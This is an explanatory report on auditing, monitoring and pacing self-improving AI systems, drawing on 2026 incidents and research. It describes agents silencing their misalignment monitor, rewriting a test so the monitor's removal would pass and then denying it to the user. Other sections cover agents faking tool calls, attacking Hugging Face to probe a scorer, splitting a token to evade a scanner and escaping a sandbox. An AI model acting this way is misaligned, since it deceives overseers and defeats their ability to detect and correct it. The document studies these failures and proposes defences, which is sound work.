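| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Checks for usefulness only | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve had the lowest rate of harm, but it also made the skills less useful. SafeEvolve-UP recovered most of the lost usefulness with two more harmful cases in 150 tasks, a difference too small to mean much. The checks for usefulness had no information about safety, yet they removed well over half of the harm and increased the number of completed tasks. An operator may therefore be able to make a skill library considerably safer just by discarding skills that do not help.

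### Assessments that look only at the model

Many of these failures happened with a foundation model whose weights never changed. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that AI companies' safety assessments could miss changes made outside the weights. They say the companies already test models with good scaffolds, but largely base the timing of new tests on training events. Google DeepMind's framework refers to the end of a post-training run, and Anthropic's to a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements after training. A system could rewrite its scaffold between two assessments without meeting any of these conditions. OpenAI's framework also covers agents that substantially advance what AI can do, including agents that the company uses only internally.

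The DGM supports the basic point, since its SWE-bench score more than doubled while its model stayed the same. Assessments triggered only by training would have missed that change. But retesting after every scaffold change would still miss the permission failure, in which an outside service changed while the model and the program stayed the same. Operators therefore also need to retest after changes to the rules or services a system depends on. Yunbei Zhang and colleagues suggest recording which rules each stored score was based on, so that operators can tell which scores are out of date when those rules change.

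Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also propose a way to tell whether a system that keeps revising its own work will level off. Let $V_0$ be the quality of its first version, $B$ the highest quality it can reach, and $\eta_t$ its expected gain in round $t$. The gains cannot add up to more than the room available:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t \le B - V_0$$

A system that starts at 0.20 with a ceiling of 0.50 can therefore have at most 30 rounds with a gain of 0.01 or more. The argument is that $B$ stays fixed as long as the agent can reach the same set of changes. A new tool might enlarge that set. For example, an agent that writes a script to isolate an unreliable test can then check repairs it could not check before. The frozen model would still impose a final ceiling, but progress toward it could come in jumps.

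The inequality is correct but less useful to an auditor than it may seem. A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, so it has to level off even if the agent keeps gaining new abilities. The inequality also cannot be used to predict when the gains will come. A system could make no progress for 100 rounds and then make most of its progress in one. A flat score does not mean that a system is safe, either. In the consent tasks where Yunbei Zhang's group counted failures, 564 of 626 unsafe selections were exactly as efficient to run as the program before them, so an auditor who watched only for gains in efficiency would have seen no change.

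The argument also assumes that a new scaffold can enlarge the set of reachable changes and that a frozen model ultimately limits how far the system can improve. Nobody has measured either effect. The DGM's improvement is consistent with the first assumption but does not prove it, because the first agent might have solved many of the same tasks given more attempts. In that case, the better scaffold only helped it solve them sooner.

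Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found that current systems level off. On their 55 programming tasks, Claude Sonnet's average gain per round of revision fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029. However, work on a task ended once it was solved, and the task stayed in the average without adding further gains. The remaining tasks were also harder. These factors could explain some of the decline even if there were no limit on what the agent could reach.

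They also examined 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a company. On average, each step in a session changed about 0.77 times as much code as the one before. But human programmers showed the same pattern, with a factor of 0.86, in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools. Early changes to a program are often large and later ones small, whoever makes them. The researchers acknowledge that their data therefore cannot show why the AI sessions levelled off.

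They propose an experiment that could distinguish between the explanations, but they have not run it. It would keep the model fixed and start the agent with no tools, then add the ability to run tests, then code search, and finally the ability to write and keep its own tools. Every version would work on the same tasks for the same number of rounds, even after solving them. The researchers would count how many tasks each version solved in at least one of many attempts. If that number rose with the new abilities, the scaffold would have extended what the model can do. If it stayed the same, assessing the model alone would have missed nothing on those tasks.

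## Explaining behaviour after the fact

When a self-improving system does something harmful, auditors need separate records to establish what the system did, which modification caused that behaviour, and why the system made and kept that modification.

| Question | Main record | What the record can miss |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system do? | Logs of commands, tool calls and network traffic | Actions outside the logged environment, and entries the agent faked |
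| Which modification caused it? | Code differences between versions, with the lineage | Changes that matter only in combination, and causes outside the code |
| Why did the system make the change and keep it? | Prompts, written reasoning and scores | Reasons the model did not write down |

The DGM's archive shows exactly which lines changed before version 114 defeated the hallucination check, and that version's perfect score explains why automatic selection would have favoured it. Neither the archive nor the score shows whether the model meant to defeat the check.

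### What an archive shows and where it stops

Version 114 was easy to trace because its lineage had only two modifications and the fault was in the edited lines. Tracing is harder in Zhang and colleagues' Hyperagents, where the meta agent has access to the whole archive, including versions that are not its ancestors. One stored note recommended combining the accuracy of version 55 with the balance of version 64. A child that combined them would still have only one recorded parent, so its lineage would omit at least one source. Investigators could trace such borrowing only if the archive also recorded what the meta agent read before it wrote the change.

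The notes are weak evidence of causes. When a meta agent recorded that version 66's measured accuracy had fallen to 52%, it attributed the drop to an overcorrection in the previous change, a guess that nobody had tested. Gong and colleagues note that a stored lesson can also lose the conditions that made it safe. They describe a repair method called MemTX, which separates writing something to memory from accepting it as true, and records where each item came from and what depends on it. With this record, an auditor who found a false note could look up the later changes that relied on it.

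A "kept" child may be one that entered the archive or one that influenced later versions. A child enters the archive if it passes a validity check, but it influences later versions only if the system chooses it as a parent or reads its results. The choice of parent is partly random, so an auditor needs the random draw, as well as the scores and the number of children at that iteration, to explain it.

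Gong and colleagues write the state of a system after $t$ rounds of improvement as

$$S_t = (B_t, A_t, \theta_t)$$

where $B_t$ is the computing environment, $A_t$ the stored prompts, memory, skills, tools and workflows, and $\theta_t$ the weights. They treat the outside environment, the procedure that proposes changes and the evaluator separately. An auditor who wants to run an old version again needs all of these. An archive of code supplies only part of $A_t$, and for systems that use a closed model, the weights are in the hands of the company that provides it. If the company withdraws that model, the archived code will still run with a newer one, but it may behave differently.

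Security measures can also cut off investigators' access to a model. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack and closed it to research. This was a reasonable precaution, but it meant that outside investigators could only read records of the model's actions and had no way to run new tests on it.

Developers also need to keep records intact when they respond to an alert. OpenAI's guide *Misalignment monitoring* tells them to preserve request identifiers, tool calls and application records when monitoring stops a task. It warns that an action may be complete before the monitor flags it, and that stopping the task does not undo the action. In a self-improving system, the completed action could be a modification that later versions have already inherited.

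### Agents that switched off their monitoring

Two incidents at OpenAI in October 2026 show how an ordinary code change can damage the records an audit needs. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI dates the first to 3 October and discovered the second on 6 October. The agents were doing routine engineering work, and nobody had asked them to evade oversight.

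Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, describes both cases. In the first, a researcher asked an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol to build evaluation tasks from feedback in a Slack channel, and told it not to post anything in Slack while searching. When the misalignment monitor stalled, the agent first decided that this instruction did not cover automatic safety alerts. It later reversed that decision and ordered a subagent to suppress the alerts, which the subagent did by emptying the lists of alert recipients. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no person received them, and the agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

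In the second case, a GPT-6 Astra agent was changing a program to match a reference version. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. Astra weakened this instruction when it passed the job to a subagent, saying only that monitoring should be kept "as appropriate" to the reference code. Both agents then read the new wording as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced a test that required monitoring with one that required its absence. When the user asked Astra directly whether it had removed the monitor, Astra said it had not.

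An auditor who relied on the agents' own summaries would have learned almost nothing about either case. The code differences, especially the changed test, show what the agents removed. To find out how a firm prohibition became permission, the auditor would also need the instructions that one agent had passed to another.

OpenAI gave neither case its highest severity rating, the only one that alerts its security team immediately, and neither run stopped automatically. The company also found several cases in which a monitored agent started a new deployment with monitoring turned off. This is a serious gap for self-improving systems, since each version creates the next. OpenAI has told its automatic reviewer to block attempts to disable misalignment monitoring. It also plans to require a safety case, an argument that monitoring is adequate, for every category of workload, and to stop any workload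 that does not meet this requirement.

### How METR investigated the Hugging Face agents

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest independent attempt to explain one of this year's incidents. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They published their report on 26 August, four weeks after agreeing on its scope. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

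The three investigators had two main records. One was a copy of the board, with about 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files, and the rest included about 63,000 separate messages. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and full written reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too much for the investigators to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol agents search and summarise the material and checked selected passages themselves. The model calls cost roughly $400,000, or about $300 per transcript, and OpenAI covered the cost with free credits.

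The investigators checked the two records against each other by picking 100 messages from the board at random and searching the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A sample of this size cannot support a much stronger claim, because even if they had traced all 100, up to about 3% of the board's messages could still have come from agents outside the set. The transcripts recorded only the start and end times of each run, so the investigators reconstructed the times of individual actions and checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls.

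The same tracing showed how practices spread. One agent created a personal mailbox on the board on 9 July, and nobody used it. About five hours later another agent created one because the main list had grown too long, and METR found no sign that it had seen the first. The next day a third agent looked at a mailbox and copied the arrangement. All three mailboxes would look alike in a list of the board's contents, but only the last was clearly a copy. An auditor who found the same fault in several versions of a self-improving system would also have to determine whether it had been copied or had arisen independently.

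METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. They could already work out the flags, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would examine their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained in the intended way. Someone reading only the action logs would suspect that the agents were looking for answers, since they were downloading private benchmark data. Their false belief about the scorer appears only in their messages and reasoning.

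METR also found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

### What METR could not settle

The agents tampered with their transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. They developed a way to make the log show one command while a different one ran. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contain faked tool calls. The faked calls that METR found were small, obvious tests. The technique left the preparations visible and could not erase earlier actions, and METR found no case of an agent successfully changing its transcript afterwards. But a successful deception would have been hard to detect, and the automated search missed some of the faked calls, including those of the agent that founded the board.

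The AI assistants were another source of uncertainty. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with an innocent-looking description, and the assistant's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying but is not confident that it would have noticed any lies.

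More data changed some of the conclusions. The investigators first thought a name on the board referred to a phase of a project. On the third visit, with a far more complete set of transcripts, they learned that it belonged to an agent that had sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. A report based on the first two visits would have missed one of the main organisers.

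A large share of the agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. An outside process probably ended their runs, but METR does not know why. Because they stopped, nobody knows whether they would have fooled the scorer they imagined. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after other agents had gained administrator rights over the service that held it. METR considers it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but cannot rule it out.

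OpenAI set the period, but it agreed the seven questions with the investigators. Six closely matched ones METR had already published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions the report points out. METR also acknowledges that it chose some of the wording partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, so the report answers the first question of an audit well and part of the third, but not the second.

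### Finding the modification responsible

An auditor with a complete archive can look for the cause by experiment. The simplest method is to run each version in a lineage on the same inputs and see where the behaviour first appears. If the behaviour persists once it starts, the auditor can test the middle version first and halve the remaining range each time, so a lineage of 80 modifications takes about seven tests. But behaviour does not always persist. In one of Yunbei Zhang's permission experiments, the program became unsafe, recovered and then became unsafe again. A halving search would have found one of the harmful changes and could have missed the other.

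Foundation models can give different answers to the same prompt, so each test needs many runs. An auditor needs about 200 runs of each version to tell one that misbehaves 10% of the time from one that misbehaves 20% of the time, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Finding where a behaviour appears does not prove that the latest change caused it alone. The last change may only have activated something that an earlier one had introduced. Auditors can test this by taking the final version and removing one modification at a time. Let $f(M)$ be the rate of bad behaviour with the full set of modifications $M$. The effect of modification $i$ is then

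$$\Delta_i = f(M) - f(M \setminus \{i\})$$

This works well when modifications act separately. The table shows two invented cases in which they do not.

| Version tested | Either change is enough | Both changes are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Both changes present | 40% | 40% |
| First removed | 40% | 0% |
| Second removed | 40% | 0% |
| Both removed | 0% | 0% |

If either change is enough to cause the behaviour, removing them one at a time makes both look harmless. If both are needed, each appears to cause the whole 40%. Removing the two together distinguishes these cases. The interaction between changes $i$ and $j$ is

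$$I_{ij} = f(M) - f(M \setminus \{i\}) - f(M \setminus \{j\}) + f(M \setminus \{i,j\})$$

It is −40 percentage points when either change is enough and +40 when both are needed. If the two act separately, it is zero.

Interactions can involve more than two modifications, and $m$ modifications have $2^m$ possible combinations. Testing every combination of 20 modifications would take 1,048,576 versions, or about 210 million runs at 200 runs each. Testing only the full version and every version with one or two modifications removed would take 211 versions and 42,200 runs. That is still more than eight times the 4,800 runs of an 80-iteration experiment, and it would miss a fault that any one of three modifications could cause on its own.

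Many of the combinations would not run, because later modifications build on earlier ones. If the third change adds a tool and the seventh teaches the agent to use it, removing the third breaks the seventh. The auditor then has to remove both or write a replacement, which introduces a change that was never in the lineage.

### What replay recovers

A second kind of replay starts from the stored prompt instead of the stored code. The auditor gives the model the same context repeatedly and counts how often it proposes the same change. If a harmful change appears in most replays, the prompt or the parent's code probably caused it. If it appears in only one replay in a hundred, chance played a larger part.

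Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, applied this method to systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the better versions. Most of these systems improve a solution to a task, not their own improvement procedure, but they raise the same problems of attribution. The researchers collected 121 experiments of 100 iterations each, from four systems working on 16 tasks in mathematics and programming. They stored the full code, prompts, scores and parent links of 10,672 programs and excluded any experiment they could not rerun with its original evaluator.

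Pelleriti and colleagues then took 36 moments at which an experiment had reached a new best score, and gave a model the original prompt ten times for each. Most replays produced a working program, but almost none produced the original one. The median replay score was 76% of the original's. They conclude that a model given the same context can broadly reproduce the gain, though not the specific program.

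The 76% figure compares total scores, so it does not show how much of the improvement the replays recovered. In one example that the researchers describe as a return to the parent program, the replays still reached 96% of the original score. To measure how much of a gain is reproducible, they would have to subtract the parent's score first.

Ten replays are also too few to rule out a rare event. If a harmful change appeared in none of them, its true rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. An auditor would need about 300 replays without the change to show that its rate is below 1%.

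In the same experiments, about 30% of the lines a typical run added were identical to lines its lineage had deleted, usually about five iterations earlier. Some matches may mean little, since short lines of code recur naturally. But an operator who removes a dangerous line cannot assume it will stay out, and an auditor who finds one should search the whole lineage for its first appearance instead of blaming the latest change that restored it.

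The source of an improvement can also be misidentified. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of the experiments and tuned only their numerical constants, with 24 evaluations per program. This improved 22 of them. They compared 15 of the tuned programs with the final best result of the same experiment, and 13 matched or exceeded it. An auditor who saw a new algorithm and a higher score appear together could easily credit the algorithm with a gain that better constants would have produced.

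A language model labelled every edit with one or more of nine types, such as bug fixes, tuning and new outside software, and 67.4% of the edits fell into at least two. Its labels exactly matched a human checker's on 74.5% of a sample of 200. Edits that added outside software were most strongly linked to higher scores, with odds of improvement 3.58 times as high, but the model labelled this type least reliably. These edits deserve an auditor's attention in any case, because they bring in code from outside the archive.

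The stored scores can explain why a system kept an edit without showing that the edit was an improvement. On one programming problem, a system's public score rose while its rating on the hidden tests fell by 1,610 points. Another system's hidden-test rating rose by 1,606 points on the same problem.

### When the weights change

These methods work on code because code has separate parts that a person can read and remove. A change to a model's weights may alter billions of numbers slightly, and no single number corresponds to a permission check. Robeyns and colleagues limited SICA to changing its scaffold, and they consider observability inadequate once a system changes its weights.

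The useful records are then the training data, the rewards, the order of training and saved copies of the weights. Auditors can test the saved copies on identical inputs to find when a behaviour appeared, as they would with versions of a scaffold. To find out why it appeared, they would have to train again from an earlier copy without the suspected data or reward. Retraining takes far more compute than removing an edit from a program, and the results of both are hard to interpret when a combination of changes caused the behaviour.

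Reading the training data may not reveal the cause of a behaviour either. Gong and colleagues cite research on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the trait isn't visible in that output. If a self-improving system trained on its own output, a reviewer could approve every example and still miss what the next version would learn. An auditor would have to record both the content of each example and which model generated it.

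In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had found training tasks that rewarded a model for breaking into parts of its environment. Those rewards are a plausible cause, but only a comparison with a model trained without them could show how much they contributed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether they can trace misbehaviour to specific training runs, and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

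When the weights and the scaffold both change, an auditor should test all four combinations of old and new. In the DGM research, switching to a newer finished model added 9.5 percentage points with the best evolved scaffold and nothing with the original one. Someone who tested the new model only with the original scaffold would have concluded that the change of model did not matter. Testing with the wrong scaffold could miss a dangerous ability in the same way.

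### How far written reasoning can explain a decision

An agent's written reasoning, the text it produces while working out what to do, is the most direct record of why it made a change. METR's account of the agents' motives relies heavily on this reasoning, which was unusually informative in that case because the agents discussed cheating openly. They put great effort into falsifying their recorded actions but showed no interest in falsifying their reasoning, apparently because they expected the scorer not to read it. METR is unsure why they expected this. One possibility is that OpenAI tries to avoid training models on the content of their reasoning.

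That practice matters because a model can learn to hide its reasons. If training penalises a model for writing down a plan to cheat, the model may stop cheating, or it may just stop writing the plan down. A self-improving system could create the same pressure without changing any weights, for example by discarding versions whose reasoning mentions the evaluator. Its meta agent could also weaken the record by accident, for example by telling the model to reason more briefly, an edit that might save money and look harmless in review.

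In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, a 2025 account of tests for hidden misbehaviour, OpenAI says its results rely on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning. It describes the field as unprepared for models that recognise when they are being tested and whose reasoning nobody can read. Since the July intrusion, OpenAI has been putting significantly more computing power into monitoring written reasoning. But in September 2026 it reported that monitorability had declined in GPT-6 Astra, so auditors should not assume that reasoning will remain as informative as it was in July.

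An agent's decision can remain unexplained even when its reasoning is readable. In both October cases, the agents considered whether the monitor should stay on and then argued themselves into weakening it. OpenAI can read those arguments, yet it says it has no satisfying explanation for the behaviour. The text shows which argument the agent accepted, but not why such a poor argument was enough or whether the agent would have found another if that one had been unavailable.

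Zorz reports that OpenAI wants to know whether the models fail to understand why monitoring matters or specifically tend to evade this kind of monitoring. It plans to build paired evaluations, resample the agents' actions from the same point, and examine the models' internal activity. A paired evaluation could give an agent two nearly identical jobs, with a misalignment monitor in the way in one and an ordinary performance log in the other. If the agent removed both equally often, carelessness would be the more likely explanation. Removing mainly the monitor would be evidence that it tends to evade this kind of monitoring.

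The same approach can test a model's stated reason. The Hugging Face agents wrote that they needed to fool a scorer that would read their transcripts. If that was their real reason, agents told that no such scorer exists should be much less likely to attempt the attack. METR could not run this test on the main research model because OpenAI had shut it down.

### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also study a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They often use a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict something from those numbers, such as whether the model is being tested. A probe may detect information that the model never writes down, so it could reveal when written reasoning leaves out the real motive.

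A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but the model may not have used it. Researchers can test this by changing the relevant activations and seeing whether the behaviour changes. If suppressing the signal for "this is a monitor" made an agent stop interfering with monitors, the signal would be part of the cause. If the agent behaved as before, the signal would only have accompanied the decision.

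Using a model's internal activity as evidence has practical limits for self-improving systems. Researchers need access to that activity, which companies do not normally provide for closed models such as those in Hyperagents. To train a probe, they also need examples with labels known to be correct, which nobody has for a model's motives. If the system changes its own weights, a probe trained on one version may fail on the next, so auditors would have to recheck the probe after each update.

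Probes might be most useful for choosing which runs to examine. In an investigation like METR's, investigators could have used them to find transcripts where the model's internal activity suggested deception but its summary did not. They would then have relied less on an AI assistant's judgment, provided they had first measured the probes' error rates.

### Research that would make explanations more reliable

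Better explanations depend on several research projects that a laboratory could run with present systems. Each project needs a target before it starts, so that people can recognise a failure. The numerical targets below are illustrative.

One project is to build logs that agents cannot alter unnoticed. A standard technique links each entry $e_t$ to everything before it by means of a short digital fingerprint:

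$$h_t = H(h_{t-1} \,\Vert\, e_t)$$

Here $H$ is a function that turns any text into a fingerprint, and the bars mean joining the two pieces together. Changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint, so an operator who keeps the latest fingerprint out of the agents' reach can detect the edit. This protects entries after the system has written them, but it would not have stopped the faked tool calls in July, because the false information was in the log from the start. A program outside the sandbox therefore has to record what actually ran.

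Researchers could test such a log by giving capable agents full control of the sandbox and rewarding them for deleting, changing or faking entries. If the agents made 300 successful alterations and the operator detected them all, researchers could be 95% confident that the operator would miss fewer than 1% of alterations of the kinds tested. The operator should also be able to reconstruct every run in which the agents crashed or reset their environment, since resets removed some activity from METR's transcripts.

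Attribution methods need a benchmark with known answers. Researchers could take real lineages of 20 modifications, plant a cause of bad behaviour in some, and leave others clean. The cause might be a single edit, two edits that act only together, two edits that are each enough alone, a false note in memory, or a switch to another model version. Auditors would receive the archive and a description of the behaviour, and try to name the cause. A method would succeed if it identified the cause in at least 90% of the cases of each type, wrongly identified a change as the cause in no more than 5% of the clean lineages, and used fewer than the 42,200 runs needed to test every pair.

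The same benchmark could test the AI assistants that search large sets of transcripts. Researchers would plant a known number of deceptive acts and count how many the assistants reported and how many they excused. METR had no such measurement for its own assistants, so it knew that they made mistakes but not how often.

Attribution might be easier if a gate required each edit to have one stated purpose and stay below a certain size. The Infinity Machine already limits an edit to 12 files, but an edit of that size can still contain many changes. A stricter limit could lead a system to split one large change into ten small ones, leaving the auditor with more combinations to test. Researchers should compare whole experiments with and without the limit, and ask auditors to find planted faults in both. The limit would be worth having if it halved the time auditors needed for each lineage and lowered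 the final score by no more than two percentage points.

The most ambitious project would make interpretability part of selection, so that a version had a better chance of becoming a parent if people could understand it. One way to measure this is to have reviewers read a version's code and notes, then predict what it will do on tasks they have not seen it attempt. If $s$ is the ordinary score and $q$ the share of correct predictions, the system could select by

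$$s + \lambda q$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much understanding counts. Human predictions are slow and expensive, so researchers would probably have to use them on a small sample of versions.

Selection could also favour code that only looks clear. To check for this, a second group of reviewers, whose predictions never affect selection, should examine the final versions from this experiment and from one that used the ordinary score. The project would succeed if this second group predicted the behaviour of the versions selected with $q$ at least ten percentage points more accurately, and also found more planted faults in them. If only the first group's predictions improved, selection would have fitted the code to those reviewers without making it easier to understand.

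## Matching the pace of self-improvement to what can be checked

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face agents took weeks, and a self-improving system can produce dozens of new versions in that time. If its operator can't speed up the checks, the remaining option is to slow the system down. This gives people time to use the checks they have, though it doesn't improve them. It also limits how many later versions build on a mistake before somebody finds it.

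In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, describes pacing as a laboratory giving itself "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes. A useful pace rule therefore needs conditions for both stopping and resuming work, and it must be clear who can override it.

### Five rules and their triggers

The table's last column lists a suggested person for the limits on iterations, edits and gains. For stops and safety cases, it follows rules OpenAI has published.

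| Rule | What triggers it | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on iterations between audits | The number of unaudited versions reaches a limit | Someone outside the team that runs the experiment |
| Smaller permitted edits | An edit, or the total change since the last audit, is too large | A reviewer who has read the whole change |
| Approval for unusual gains | A score rises by more than chance would explain | A person who has examined how the version earned it |
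| Stop when a check fails | A monitor raises a serious alert | Safety, security and research staff, if they establish that the alert is false |
| Written safety case | A training run is about to start or continue | Several senior managers review the case, and any one of them can block the run |

A cap on iterations has less effect on speed than one might expect. Suppose that a system produces $a$ versions a day and stops after every $N$ versions. Reviewers then read them at a rate of $r$ a day, and each audit takes an extra $h$ days to set up. The average pace is

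$$\frac{N}{N/a + N/r + h}$$

versions a day. With 60 new versions a day, eight reviewed a day and half a day of preparation, a cap of 80 gives 6.8 versions a day and a cap of 10 gives 5.2. The smaller cap costs less than a quarter of the pace, and it cuts the number of versions that could inherit an unnoticed fault from 79 to 9. But a system can put more work into each iteration, so the operator should cap the computing power used between audits too.

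Limits on the size of an edit have a similar gap, because many small steps can add up to a large one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained to work alone for very long periods, that wanted to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting a login token. The model then divided the token so that the scanner no longer recognised it, and openly explained why. OpenAI concluded that it had to monitor the whole sequence of actions as well as each action. For a self-improving system, the equivalent is to measure the distance $d$ between the present version and the last audited one:

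$$d(v_{\text{now}}, v_{\text{audited}}) \le D$$

If $D$ is 200 changed lines, a system that changes 40 different lines at a time has to wait for a reviewer after its fifth edit.

The threshold for an unusual gain depends on how noisy the score is. If two equally good versions each solve about half of 60 tasks, and their results are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. With a threshold of 18 points, a person would needlessly review about two of 80 such versions. With a threshold of 27 points, there would be almost no needless reviews, but a version that gained 20 points by gaming the evaluator would not trigger a review either. With 240 tasks, the operator could halve both thresholds and keep the same rate of false alarms.

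### How quickly a failed check can stop the work

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the company's rule for pausing model activity after a security alert. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects something concerning. If the system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

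The rule originally relied on people responding. Under guidelines that OpenAI published in late September, a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central service that OpenAI introduced in November and that can halt research jobs. Each job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. After a monitor or a person stops a job, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, all requests to models are refused until it recovers. The check is in the software that runs the models, rather than in the jobs' own code, because researchers constantly change that code. A self-improving system could change it too,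 so the same design would suit such a system.

If each step took as long as the rules allow, about an hour would pass between the first sign of trouble and the last output. In July, OpenAI took almost six hours after the alert to begin stopping the evaluation. An hour is still long enough for agents to take about 325 actions at the peak rate Hugging Face recorded. Control Room also stops only the model, not the programs an agent has already started.

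Who can override a stop matters as much as how quickly it happens. When the monitor pauses a session with the long-horizon model, the user decides whether to continue. This is reasonable for office work, where most alerts may be false. In a self-improvement experiment, the user is often the person who most wants the result, so a second person should confirm the decision.

### A safety case before training continues

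*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. Whoever wants to proceed must first show that the system is acceptably safe, whereas a pause comes only after something has gone wrong.

On 28 September OpenAI called for developers to apply this idea to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning (RL) run continues. In RL, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability can bring unpredicted behaviour, which makes a safety case harder to build than in aviation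 or nuclear power.

The guidelines give a veto to each of several senior managers, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. IT之家 reports that the managers responsible for a training run would also be judged on its safety case in their performance reviews. Developers should be able to trace where a misaligned model's output has gone, for example into training data or the grading of other models. Such tracing would be particularly useful for a self-improving system, whose faults can reach its successors by either route.

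OpenAI has since put part of this into practice. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and before public release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Everyone who can stop a run under these rules belongs to OpenAI or its foundation. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi says the guidelines would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully implemented them, but doubts they would be enough.

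A safety case for a self-improving system would also need an expiry condition, because the argument holds for one version in one setting and the next iteration changes the version. The case could state which parts the system may edit, how far it may move from the audited version and which model it runs on. If the system went outside any of these limits, it would have to stop until someone revised the argument.

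### What the companies paused in 2026, and what resumed

Both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work during 2026 because their checks had fallen behind.

| Work affected | What resumed | What stayed restricted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal use of the long-horizon model | Limited access, several weeks before 20 July | Access remained limited and monitored |
| OpenAI: RL training of the latest models intended for release | Smaller-scale work, after two weeks | Many jobs with the Astra model still waited for more secure environments on 18 August |
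| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | Restarted on 28 August | Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models, after the September network failure | Resumed on 1 October | No live internet access during training |
| Anthropic: cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Internal and external tests, by 31 August | Outside testers must follow new safety practices |
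| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | Most RL, by 31 August | Some environments awaited manual review or a better monitor |

OpenAI withdrew the long-horizon model after it got around its sandbox and posted its work publicly, despite an instruction to share the result only on Slack. The model spent an hour finding the weakness, whereas earlier models had given up. Before restoring access, OpenAI built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added the monitor that follows whole sequences of actions.

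OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The replays are limited evidence, because the model did not always attempt the same action again. By 20 July, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention since the model's return.

That day, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were running in an evaluation, and OpenAI acknowledges that its monitoring at the time did not cover all training and testing with tools. The stricter rules for internal use could not have stopped work they did not cover.

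OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date the largest RL run restarted and says that new safety and security requirements were in place by then. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report, dates the end of the September pause to 1 October. It adds that, according to OpenAI, the training monitor itself had detected the September failure. That is an improvement on July, when the agents were online for days before OpenAI discovered them.

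OpenAI's later accounts support the report that training resumed offline. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from 23 October, describes offline environments and a campaign in which the company's strongest models attacked the new boundaries. The findings include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. In November, OpenAI called training without live internet access the responsible approach for now.

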